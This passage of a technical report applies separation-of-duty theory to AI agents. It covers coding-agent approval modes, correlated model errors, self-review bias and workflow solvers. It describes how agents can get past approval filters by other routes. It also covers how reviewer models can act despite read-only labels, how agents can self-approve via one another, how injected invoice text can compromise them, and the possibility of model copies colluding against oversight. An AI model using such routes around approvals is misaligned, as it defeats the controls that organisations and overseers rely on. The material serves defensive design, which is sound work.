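The study covered 13 configurations. Codex has three: Ask, in which the user reviews requests; Auto, in which a second language model reviews them; and Full Access, which has no reviewer. OpenCode has a Build mode and a Plan mode. Gemini CLI has four modes, each with or without review by a model. The middle columns give the number of outcomes by the size of the smallest coalition.

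| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Not achievable | v | m̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
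| Gemini Default + review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit + review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo + review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan + review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 |

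Codex can achieve 599 outcomes in Full Access mode, only two more than in Ask and Auto. The main difference is who has to take part. In Ask and Auto, the main assistant can achieve 53% of the achievable outcomes alone, while in Full Access it can achieve all of them alone. An organisation that relied on the approval prompt for separation of duty would lose that separation by switching to Full Access, even though a list of what the system can do would look almost the same.

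OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent can still run commands and hand work to other agents. It can therefore achieve the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, all without the user's involvement. Someone who read the settings would probably wrongly leave the planning agent out of the authorised set for a step that edits files. Gemini's Plan mode, in contrast, removes the agent's ability to run commands, which reduces the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

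Model review in Gemini doesn't change which outcomes are achievable, but it adds a participant to nearly all of them. In Default mode, the average number of participants per outcome rises from 1.857 to 2.837. Eleven outcomes finish before the review, so one principal can still achieve those alone.

Chen and colleagues also explain that some approval rules fail because a filter that inspects requests can stop a request in one form and miss another with the same effect. A sandbox limits what a running program can access, however the request is written. The researchers compared these controls on eight file-deletion outcomes in Codex. In Ask and Auto, the filter sends direct deletion requests to a reviewer, but five of the outcomes involved files inside the assistant's working folder, which it could delete by other means without approval. The other three involved files outside that folder, where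 the sandbox blocked the assistant, so it still needed the reviewer's approval. They reported their findings privately to OpenAI and OpenCode before publication.

Reviewers can also have authority to act. The model that reviews requests in Codex Auto runs under a profile labelled read-only, but could achieve 134 outcomes by itself. Most were reads, but 27 changed something, such as the state of a terminal session or an open database transaction. The label describes the model's access to files, and these changes do not go through the file system. A modeller should therefore consider whether a reviewer belongs in the authorised sets of the steps it reviews.

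### Replicating authority and separating it

Adding an agent to a system can replicate authority or separate it. *Authority replication* lets the new agent achieve an outcome that another principal can already achieve without it. *Authority separation* makes the new agent necessary, so the existing principal can no longer achieve that outcome without it. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two using the existing principal's score on a measure called Principal Authority, which replication leaves unchanged and separation lowers.

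Codex is an example of both. In Ask mode, the main assistant achieves 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764, and the user scores 0.233. If the main assistant starts further assistants, each also scores 0.764, and its own score stays the same. In Full Access, with no reviewer, the main assistant scores 1.000. The difference from 0.764 comes from separation.

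An agent's name is a poor guide to how much authority it replicates. OpenCode's Explore agent, which looks around a codebase, scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's Investigator scores 0.115 without model review, and its CLI Help agent scores zero. The clearest example of separation is Gemini's Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user anything. Turning on model review there lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer a score of 0.450.

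In the WSP, replication adds a name to an authorised set, which can make an assignment possible if the organisation accepts the new agent as a different principal from the one it resembles. Separation requires a change to the steps. If the smallest coalition for an outcome is an assistant and a reviewer, nobody can perform the step alone, so its authorised set is empty. The modeller should split it into a performing step and an approving step, give each its own authorised set, and add a separation rule between them. Otherwise the solver will report that the workflow is impossible, even though the step only needs two participants.

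Chen and colleagues did not design their measures for this purpose. Their results apply to particular versions of three coding agents, and a company would have to define its own outcomes for steps such as approving an invoice. The measures weight all outcomes equally, however harmful or likely they are. They also treat a human reviewer who approves nearly everything the same as a careful one, and count a reviewing model as a separate principal even if it shares the assistant's weaknesses.

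The researchers may also have missed routes. An undiscovered route can only make an outcome easier to achieve, so the true System Authority may be higher than reported, and any given outcome may need fewer participants. The reported Principal Authority could be too high or too low, since a new route might raise one principal's score and make a reviewer unnecessary.

### What errors in an authorised set do to the check

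If an authorised set omits an agent that has permission, the check can report that a workflow is impossible when it isn't. Suppose the modeller of the invoice workflow overlooks B's permission to approve invoices, perhaps because B holds it through a group. A has to enter the invoice and so may not approve it, which leaves no agent in the model to perform the approval step, s3. The organisation might then loosen a rule or widen a scope unnecessarily.

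If the authorised set for a step includes an agent that cannot perform it, the check can report that the workflow is possible when it will get stuck. Suppose C lost its permission to send payments when it moved to production, but still appears in the authorised set for s4. A enters the invoice and B approves it, so only C is left to release the payment. The solver finds a valid assignment, but every real run stops after the invoice is approved and before the supplier is paid.

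A missing route can cause a worse error, because the workflow may appear to run normally. Suppose A can run commands on a server where the payment software is already logged in. A's scope does not include sending payments, but A could enter an invoice and pay it without B or C. The solver would still correctly report a valid assignment. Adding A to the authorised set for s4 would not reveal the problem either, because a larger authorised set never removes a valid assignment. The organisation has to close the route or enforce the rules on payments sent that way.

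It therefore makes sense to keep two lists for each step. The solver's list should contain only principals that can perform the step under the conditions in which it will run, using a route that the workflow system controls and records. The list for checking separation of duty should contain every principal that might achieve the same outcome by any route. For releasing a payment, A belongs on the separation list but not the solver's, and somebody should investigate that difference before the agents start work.

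## Deciding when two agents count as different

A solver tests the rule s2 ≠ s3 by comparing two names. That works for human staff, because two names on a payroll normally belong to two people. But an administrator can copy the agent that enters invoices, give the copy its own name and let it approve the original's work. The rule holds because the names differ, even though the copy will probably miss the same errors as the original.

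### Why a second performer helps

Control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) aims to make privileges harder to abuse without an accomplice. A second person also tends to notice honest mistakes. Both benefits depend on facts about people. Two clerks have learned the job differently, so a trick that fools one may not fool the other. A clerk who wants to steal has to approach a colleague, who may refuse and report it.

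Agents may lack these protections. Two agents running on the same model may misread a blurred invoice in the same way. A supplier can hide instructions in an invoice, and both agents receive them if both read it. An employee who writes the prompts for both agents can commit fraud without an accomplice. Researchers also worry that copies of one model might cooperate to escape oversight.

Which of these problems a separation rule prevents depends on how the two agents differ:

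| What differs | What the difference can stop | What the agents may still share |
|---|---|---|
| running copy | bad text in one agent's working memory affecting the other | key, permissions, model |
| credential | a thief with one stolen key acting as both agents | permissions, model |
| scope | one agent carrying out both steps | model |
| model family | faults peculiar to one model | vendor, training data |
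| vendor | a bad update from one company | training data, common mistakes |
| person or organisation represented | one person directing both agents | model, vendor |

### Copies, credentials and scopes

Two running copies of an agent have separate working memories, so malicious text that reaches one does not reach the other unless somebody passes it on. But if they use the same key, the log cannot show which copy acted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that attackers can steal keys that several agents share. It recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. For agents that can move money, *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) also calls for one identity per running instance, along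 with a persistent identifier and a registered purpose.

Once each agent has an identity, software can enforce a separation rule. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that agents rely on. In its governed mode, the principal who publishes a version must not be its author. The system checks this at the interface that changes a document's status, so a faulty client program cannot skip the check. But an agent and its copy would pass if each had its own identity. As *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes, agents can route requests through one another, so separation can then turn into self-approval.

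Different scopes give stronger protection, though sometimes against the takeover of only one agent. In the invoice workflow, B may approve invoices but not enter them, so an attacker who takes over B cannot do both. A has permission for both steps, so only the workflow system's record of who entered the invoice stops A from approving an invoice it entered.

### The case for accepting a shared model

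Separate permissions and contexts can limit the damage a compromised agent does, even when every agent runs on the same model. Suppose a fraudulent supplier takes control of agent A through an email while A is registering the supplier. A can enter a false invoice but has no permission to release money. Agent B reviews the invoice in a fresh context, where it sees the purchase orders but not the email. If none matches, B can reject the invoice. Running B on a different model but giving it A's whole conversation would probably protect the payment less, because B would then read the malicious email too.

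In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fresh context helps when a model reviews its own work. They tested ten models on tasks such as writing software patches and handling email. In some trials, the model rated its action in the same response or in the next turn of the conversation. In others, it rated the action in a new conversation, where the action was presented as material from the user.

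The models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when they had just taken it in the same conversation. In a new conversation, a patch that passed software tests received a higher rating than one that failed in about 99% of comparisons. That fell to 92% when the rating came in the next turn, and 89% when it came in the same response. In one setting, staying in the conversation made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably remove the bias.

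Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from the patch's position in the conversation. An organisation with only one model can therefore improve its reviews considerably by starting each one in a new conversation.

This removes the leniency but not the gaps in the model's knowledge. If the model has learned the wrong tax rule, it may apply that rule both when entering an invoice and when approving one.

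### How often models make the same mistakes

Using a second model would solve this problem if different models made unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. In the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

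On the leaderboards, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. This avoids counting two good models as similar just because both are usually right. On average, the models agreed 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where random choice among the wrong answers would give about 13%. On HELM they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

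Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only modestly. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable models from different companies. On Hugging Face the difference was 6.6 points, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which makes independent checks harder to achieve.

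Approving an invoice means judging another agent's work, so Kim and colleagues' test of models as judges is more relevant here. They used each judge's own answers as the answer key for marking other models. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because a wrong answer was marked correct when the judge had given it too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this effect with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

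κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a higher score means their mistakes overlap more. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

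Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

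Adding more judges does not fix this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and measured how strongly the models' errors correlated. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges with average correlation φ is then

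k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

By this formula, nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. Two other sets of questions gave 2.35 and 2.48 votes. Two judges with a correlation of 0.391 would provide about 1.4 votes.

Human judges are not fully independent either. Kohli's corresponding figures for people range from 4.0 to 5.8 votes. People also disagree on many of the test items, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. Even so, in all three tests, people provided 1.6 to 2.7 times as many independent votes as the models.

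### How much a different model reduces joint errors

A panel decides by majority vote, but a false invoice has to get past both the agent that enters it and the one that approves it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that fits this situation. Suppose two reviewers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

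p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is what independent reviewers would let through, and the rest comes from shared errors. The total can never exceed the error rate of the better reviewer. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table applies these figures to two agents that check the same invoices:

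| Share of false invoices the first agent accepts | Share the second accepts | Correlation | Share both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.36 | 1.7% |

In this example, moving the second agent to another family lowers the share of false invoices that get through from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the family but using a more accurate reviewer lowers it to 1.7%. An organisation that switches families and gets a less accurate reviewer could end up worse off.

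The measured benefit of mixing model families was also small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. With one method, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families gave no advantage. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. Testing the actual pair on known bad invoices would therefore make more sense than choosing it by family.

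These family comparisons used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the results might differ for written answers. The models also judged fixed claims independently, whereas an approving agent sees what another agent has already entered. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. None of these studies tested invoices or the strongest models available in late 2026.

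A second model can still catch some errors, and it guards against a fault or bad update that affects only one model family. Because the measured gain is small, an organisation should first separate the agents' contexts and scopes, then add a different model for steps where a shared mistake would have serious consequences.

### The people behind the agents

Even agents on different models may take instructions from the same person. Suppose Dana, the accounts clerk, is allowed to both enter and approve invoices, and agents A and B act on her behalf. If A enters an invoice and B approves it, s2 ≠ s3 is satisfied because the agents are different, but Dana directs both steps. The rule also needs to compare the users the agents act for. The same problem arises if one administrator can edit both agents' prompts.

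How far an organisation can enforce this depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) distinguishes systems where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. In the first case, the organisation can assign different people to control A and B. When other organisations run some of the agents, it has to rely on agreements with them or on what it can verify about them.

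Agents that represent different organisations may check each other better because their interests conflict. A buyer's agent, for example, has instructions to dispute an overcharge that a seller's agent would let through. But if both run on the same model, they may still misread the contract in the same way.

### What official guidance requires

Under AC-5, organisations should divide functions among "different individuals or roles", and staff who administer access controls should not administer audits. AC-5 does not mention models. Read literally, the reference to roles could allow two copies of one agent to count as separate if each has its own role.

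Elsewhere in the catalogue, NIST sets a stricter test of independence for filters that inspect data moving between security domains. Under control AC-4(27), two filters count as independent if they use different code and supporting libraries, such as image libraries from two vendors, and run as separate processes. The control does not apply to agents that approve invoices, but it is a precedent for requiring different models when the concern is shared software faults. The studies of correlated errors suggest that models from two vendors may still be less independent than they would appear under such a rule.

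Guidance on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends separating duties through roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. It recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a human as well for high-stakes ones. It does not require the approving agents to run on different models. It also advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out leaving large payments to agents alone.

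ExecutiveGov reports that NIST plans to adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI, with versions for single agents and multi-agent systems, so more specific requirements may follow. For now, organisations have to decide for themselves how different two agents must be to count as different.

### Writing the choice into the rules

Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, show how to express this choice. In their example, two different people from the same department might have to sign and countersign a note confirming that goods have arrived. Their model divides users into groups and combines these into larger groups, with as many levels as the organisation needs. Each group must lie inside a single group at the next level.

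For agents, the levels can be running copies, model families and vendors. Suppose A and B run on one model and C runs on a model from a different family, but the same vendor trained both. With one running copy of each agent, the groups are:

- level 1, running copies: {A}, {B}, {C};
- level 2, model families: {A, B}, {C};
- level 3, vendors: {A, B, C}.

The rule s ≁ᵢ t requires the performers of steps s and t to come from different groups at level i, and s ∼ᵢ t requires them to come from the same group. The original rule s2 ≠ s3 is therefore s2 ≁₁ s3. The assignment A, A, B, C, B satisfies all four rules of the invoice workflow at level 1, but not at the higher levels:

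| Steps to separate | Performers | Different copies? | Different model families? | Different vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s3 | A and B | yes | no | no |
| s2 and s3 | A and B | yes | no | no |
| s3 and s4 | B and C | yes | yes | no |
| s4 and s5 | C and B | yes | yes | no |

At the model level, the assignment violates s2 ≁₂ s3 because A enters the invoice, B approves it, and both run on the same model. No other assignment can satisfy this rule, because only A may enter invoices and only A or B may approve them.

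The organisation can choose a level for each rule. If it requires different model families only between s3 and s4 and between s4 and s5, the assignment A, A, B, C, B remains valid. These choices also determine how many model families the workflow needs.

A separation rule at the vendor level also covers the levels below it, because performers from different vendors use different models and are different copies. A binding rule covers the levels above it, since two steps performed by the same copy also have the same model and vendor. The modeller therefore needs at most one separation rule and one binding rule for each pair of steps. The two can be combined, as in the example of different people from the same department. Crampton and colleagues prove that the methods that keep small workflows manageable still work with such nested groups.

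The groups must be nested, though, and grouping by company name doesn't guarantee that. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. If two companies sell the same underlying model, two agents can have different vendors but the same model. It is safer to define the vendor as whoever trained the underlying model, and to put two agents in one group when their origins are unclear.

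Grouping agents by user does not fit into this hierarchy. A and C may act for Dana while B acts for someone else, even though A and B share a model. The modeller needs a separate grouping for users and can then require the agents performing two steps to differ in both model family and user. This is allowed under the general definition, which treats a constraint as a list of permitted combinations, but the proof for nested groups does not directly cover it.

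### When an agent is still the same agent

For binding of duty, the organisation has to decide when an agent still counts as the same agent. Suppose it adds the rule s1 = s2, which requires the agent that checks a supplier's bank details to enter the supplier's invoice too. In the assignment above, A performs both steps, but it might restart, lose its notes or move to a new version of its model between them.

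An employee who returns to a case after a weekend normally has the same responsibility for it, much the same judgement and some memory of the details. For an agent, responsibility depends on its credential, judgement on its model, and memory on its stored context.

| Event between the steps | Same credential? | Same model? | Same knowledge of the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| restart with saved notes | yes | yes | as far as the notes go |
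| restart without notes | yes | yes | no |
| model update with saved notes | yes | no | as far as the notes go |
| another copy takes over with the same key | yes | yes | only if the copies share notes |

The same credential may be enough if the binding rule exists to make one principal accountable. If the rule exists because A has already examined the supplier, A's notes matter more, because a restarted agent with no record of the bank details cannot notice that they have changed, even if it has the same name and key.

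An agent's credentials reveal little about whether its model has changed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's identity into a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, its cryptographic keys, and a link to the human responsible for it. The paper points out that the keys can remain valid after somebody replaces the model. SPIFFE, a standard for giving software services cryptographic identities, does not solve this problem because it certifies which machine or container is running, but not which model. An organisation can fingerprint the model file if it runs the model itself, but if it rents the model, it usually has to trust the version name that the vendor reports.

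The architecture in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* fixes the model version and can trigger a new evaluation when that version changes. Many frameworks identify an agent by its place in the workflow, but Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that a retry may reach a different process.

An update can also weaken separation if the organisation records the updated version of A as a new principal, A′. A could then enter an invoice on Monday and A′ could approve it on Tuesday, using the same key and perhaps the same notes. This would satisfy s2 ≠ s3 because the names differ.

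It is safer to treat A and its updated version A′ as the same agent for separation rules, but as different agents for binding rules until somebody confirms that the update preserved what those rules rely on. If both versions belong to one model family, the modeller can do this by writing separation rules at level 2 and binding rules at level 1. A run already in progress may then need the old version to finish its bound steps. If the update moves A to another model family, level 2 would count A and A′ as different, so the separation rule should also compare credentials.

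## Searching for a valid assignment

Once an organisation has defined its steps, authorised sets and rules, it must check whether any assignment satisfies them all. A person can do this by hand for the invoice workflow. Larger workflows need a program, whose running time depends on the types of rule and the numbers of steps and principals.

### Solving the invoice workflow by elimination

The authorised sets allow 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments. Only A may enter the invoice (s2), so the search starts there and applies one rule at a time:

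| Rule applied | Consequence | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | A enters the invoice | 16 |
| s2 ≠ s3 | A cannot approve, so B does | 8 |
| s1 ≠ s3 | B cannot register the supplier, so A does | 4 |
| s3 ≠ s4 | B cannot release the payment, so C does | 2 |
| s4 ≠ s5 | C cannot reconcile the account, so B does | 1 |
| s3 ≠ s5 (optional) | B approved, so B cannot reconcile either | 0 |

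The only assignment that satisfies the first four rules is A, A, B, C, B. The auditor's fifth rule excludes it, so the workflow can no longer be completed.

The conflict comes from the last three steps. With the fifth rule, approving, releasing and reconciling need three different agents. A cannot approve because it entered the invoice, and it has no permission to release or reconcile, so only B and C are left for the three steps.

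In this search, each rule left a single candidate for the next step, so the program did not have to try alternatives. In most larger workflows, some steps still have several candidates after the program has applied every rule. The program then picks one, applies the rules again, and goes back to try another if some step has no candidates left.

### Why the problem is hard in general

Wang and Li proved that the WSP is NP-hard even if every rule is a simple separation of duty. So no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

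The proof uses graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to colour the points with a limited number of colours so that joined points always differ. In the corresponding workflow, each point is a step, each colour is a user who may perform every step, and each line is a separation rule. A valid assignment is then a valid colouring. A fast method for every workflow would therefore also be a fast method for graph colouring, which is NP-hard even with three colours.

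This difficulty is easy to miss. Crampton published a fast algorithm for a workflow model that includes separation rules, but Wang and Li found that it was incorrect and confirmed the error with him.

A program can always quickly determine whether a workflow with only binding rules can be completed. But a looser form of binding, which requires the performer of one step to have performed at least one of several others, makes the problem NP-hard even without separation rules.

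Finding a valid assignment is difficult, but once a solver has produced one, anyone can check it against the authorised sets and rules in a single pass. A result that no valid assignment exists is harder to check, because there may be no short proof that every assignment fails.

### Why a small number of steps helps

Wang and Li's proof uses workflows with far more steps than users, which they say is rare in practice. Cohen, Crampton and colleagues (2014), in *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, acknowledge that the literature doesn't directly support this assumption. They instead cite two studies of organisations that found about 25 users for every job role, and reason that a single workflow involves only a few roles.

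Even a small workflow can have too many assignments to try one by one. With 10 steps and 100 users who may perform all of them, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments. Wang and Li found a faster method for workflows with only separation rules. If a workflow has k steps, the program can leave any step with at least k authorised users until last, because the other k − 1 steps can use at most k − 1 of those users. It only has to search the steps with fewer than k authorised users, which gives at most kᵏ combinations.

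For 10 steps, that is at most 10 billion combinations, whether the organisation has 100 users or 100,000. The total time is at most proportional to kᵏ⁺¹n, where k is the number of steps and n is the size of the input. Computer scientists call such a problem *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that the part of the running time that grows faster than polynomially depends only on one number, here k, and the rest grows polynomially.

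Wang and Li proved that this remains true when the workflow also has binding rules. It is probably false if rules can use arbitrary relations between users, such as "has a conflict of interest with". Cohen and colleagues then identified a large class of rules that keep the problem tractable, which they call *user-independent*. A rule is user-independent if swapping the identities of the users never changes whether an assignment satisfies it. Formally, if π satisfies the rule and φ is any permutation of the users, then the assignment that gives each step s to φ(π(s)) satisfies it too.

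Separation and binding of duty are user-independent, and so is a rule requiring at least three different principals across five given steps. Cohen and colleagues note that every constraint in the US standard for role-based access control is user-independent. A rule that a particular agent must perform at least three steps is not user-independent, and neither are authorised sets, because both name particular users. The WSP is challenging because it combines user-independent constraints with authorised sets.

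### Searching over groups of steps

User-independent rules depend only on which steps have the same principal. A program can therefore start by dividing the steps into groups, each performed by a different principal. Researchers call such a division a *pattern*. The assignment A, A, B, C, B has the pattern {s1, s2}, {s3, s5}, {s4}.

Five steps have 52 possible patterns, ten have 115,975, and twenty have about 5.2 × 10¹³. These counts, known as Bell numbers, do not depend on the number of principals.

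When a pattern obeys the rules, the program still has to find agents for it. Each group needs an agent with permission for all its steps, and no agent can take two groups. This is a *matching* problem, and standard algorithms solve it quickly even with many agents. In the pattern above, only A can take {s1, s2} and only B can take {s3, s5}. B and C both have permission for {s4}, but B already has {s3, s5}, so C takes it.

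Of the 52 patterns for the invoice workflow, 15 obey the four original rules, and this pattern is the only one of those that the three agents can fill. Adding the fifth rule leaves ten patterns. Six of them have four or five groups, too many for three agents. The other four put entering the invoice in the same group as releasing the payment or reconciling the account, and no agent may do both. The agents therefore can't fill any of the ten, which confirms the result of the elimination.

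Listing every pattern is impractical for 20 steps. Karapetyan, Parkes and colleagues (2016) avoid this in *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints* by building patterns one step at a time. Each new step either joins an existing group or starts a new one. After each placement, the program checks the rules and tries to match the groups to users. If either check fails, it skips every pattern that would build on that placement.

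Here is how such a search handles the invoice workflow with all five rules, taking the steps in the order s2, s3, s1, s4, s5:

1. Step s2 starts the first group.
2. Step s3 cannot join s2, so it starts a second group.
3. Step s1 cannot join s3. In a group of its own, it would leave three groups competing for A and B. It therefore joins s2.
4. Step s4 cannot join s3. It cannot join s1 and s2 either, because no agent may perform all three. It starts a third group.
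5. Step s5 cannot join s3 or s4 because of the rules, and no agent could perform it together with s1 and s2. A fourth group would need a fourth agent.

No alternatives remain, so the workflow has no valid assignment. The program has tried 13 placements and never completed a pattern.

By Hall's theorem, matching fails only when some set of groups has fewer possible performers between them than there are groups. In the third step above, the three groups {s1}, {s2} and {s3} would have had only A and B. If a program reports such a set, the organisation can see why matching failed.

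The order in which the program considers the steps also affects the size of the search. Karapetyan and colleagues' program starts with the most restricted steps, such as those with many separation rules. In tests with 40 steps, this order reduced the search from about 57 billion partial patterns to about a million. There are about 1.6 × 10³⁵ complete patterns for 40 steps.

In the worst case, the running time still grows roughly as fast as the number of patterns. Cohen and colleagues showed that if a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is true, no algorithm for user-independent rules can do substantially better.

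### What solvers can handle

Few organisations publish their workflows, so little real data is available for testing solvers. Karapetyan and colleagues tested their program on three workflows from earlier research: a trip request with five steps, IT financial reporting with seven, and budgeting for quality management with nine. It correctly solved six versions of these, three satisfiable and three not, in under a millisecond each.

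For larger sizes, Karapetyan and colleagues generated artificial workflows, choosing the number of separation rules so that about half had a valid assignment. These cases are the hardest because a solver soon finds one of many valid assignments when there are fewer rules, and soon reaches a contradiction when there are more. They argue that real workflows may also lie near this boundary, because organisations tend to add rules until the work can no longer be completed, or start with too many and relax them until it can.

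An organisation does not need a specialised program. Karapetyan and Gutin tested three general-purpose solvers on hard artificial workflows with ten times as many users as steps. They compared three ways of describing the problem:

- a yes/no variable for each step and user, recording whether that user performs that step;
- the same variables, plus one for each pair of steps, recording whether they have the same performer;
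- one variable per step, whose value is the user who performs it.

The table gives the largest number of steps for which the median solving time stayed under 60 seconds, using a single processor thread.

| Solver | Step and user | Plus pairs of steps | One variable per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools | 19 | 50 | 41 |
| SAT4J | 16 | 47 | not supported |
| Z3 | 10 | 43 | 34 |

How the problem was described made more difference than which solver was used. The variables for pairs of steps let a solver work out which steps share a user before it assigns individual users. With those variables, OR-Tools' solving time for 18-step workflows grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. Karapetyan and colleagues' specialised program solved workflows with 18 steps and more than 100 million users in under a second.

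An earlier comparison, *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (Cohen, Crampton and colleagues, 2015), had more mixed results. It tested the first pattern-based program against SAT4J, which was given only variables for steps and users. SAT4J was usually faster on lightly constrained workflows but failed on several heavily constrained ones, mostly because it ran out of memory.

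For a workflow as small as the invoice example, one variable per step is enough. This is the whole problem in MiniZinc, a modelling language that works with many solvers, including OR-Tools:

```
enum Agent = {A, B, C};

var {A, B}: s1;   % register supplier
var {A}:    s2;   % enter invoice
var {A, B}: s3;   % approve invoice
var {B, C}: s4;   % release payment
var {B, C}: s5;   % reconcile account

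constraint s1 != s3;
constraint s2 != s3;
constraint s3 != s4;
constraint s4 != s5;
% constraint s3 != s5;   % optional fifth rule

solve satisfy;
```

The solver returns A, A, B, C, B. Removing the first percent sign from the line with the fifth rule makes it report that the model is unsatisfiable. A binding rule would use `=` in place of `!=`. To require different model families, the modeller can number the families and compare the numbers. If A and B share a model and C uses another, the extra lines are:

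```
array[Agent] of int: family = [1, 1, 2];
constraint family[s2] != family[s3];
```

Some rules treat particular principals differently, so they are not user-independent. For example, an organisation might require a person to approve any invoice that a particular vendor's agent enters. Karapetyan and Gutin show how to handle such a rule by splitting it into cases. In one case, only that vendor's agents may enter the invoice and only people may approve it. In the other, that vendor's agents may not enter the invoice, and anyone with permission may approve it. The workflow can be completed if either case has a valid assignment.

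Each rule of this kind at most doubles the number of cases, so a handful are practical to handle. In the experiments, checks using the description with pairs of steps took about as long with these rules as without them.

### What changes when agents can be copied

The research so far assumes a fixed set of users, but an administrator can often easily start another copy of an agent, which changes the problem. The derivation below is original, although it builds on Wang and Li's shortcut.

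Call each combination of a model and a scope a *kind* of agent, so that copies of A all belong to one kind. Suppose that the organisation can start as many copies as it likes, and that its separation rules only require different copies. Then, if it has no other rules:

**A workflow has a valid assignment exactly when every step has at least one authorised kind of agent.**

This is because each step can have its own new copy of an authorised kind of agent. All the performers are then different, so every separation rule holds. If some step has no authorised kind, copying cannot help, because a copy has the same permissions as the original. Under Wang and Li's shortcut, free copying gives every step with an authorised kind at least k candidates, so no step needs a search.

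Separation rules alone therefore never prevent the workflow from being completed, however many there are. The payment example had no valid assignment with agents P and Q, but adding a second copy of P is enough to complete it. The search is now just a check for steps whose authorised set is empty. Rules that require a minimum number of principals can also be satisfied, as long as that minimum doesn't exceed the number of steps.

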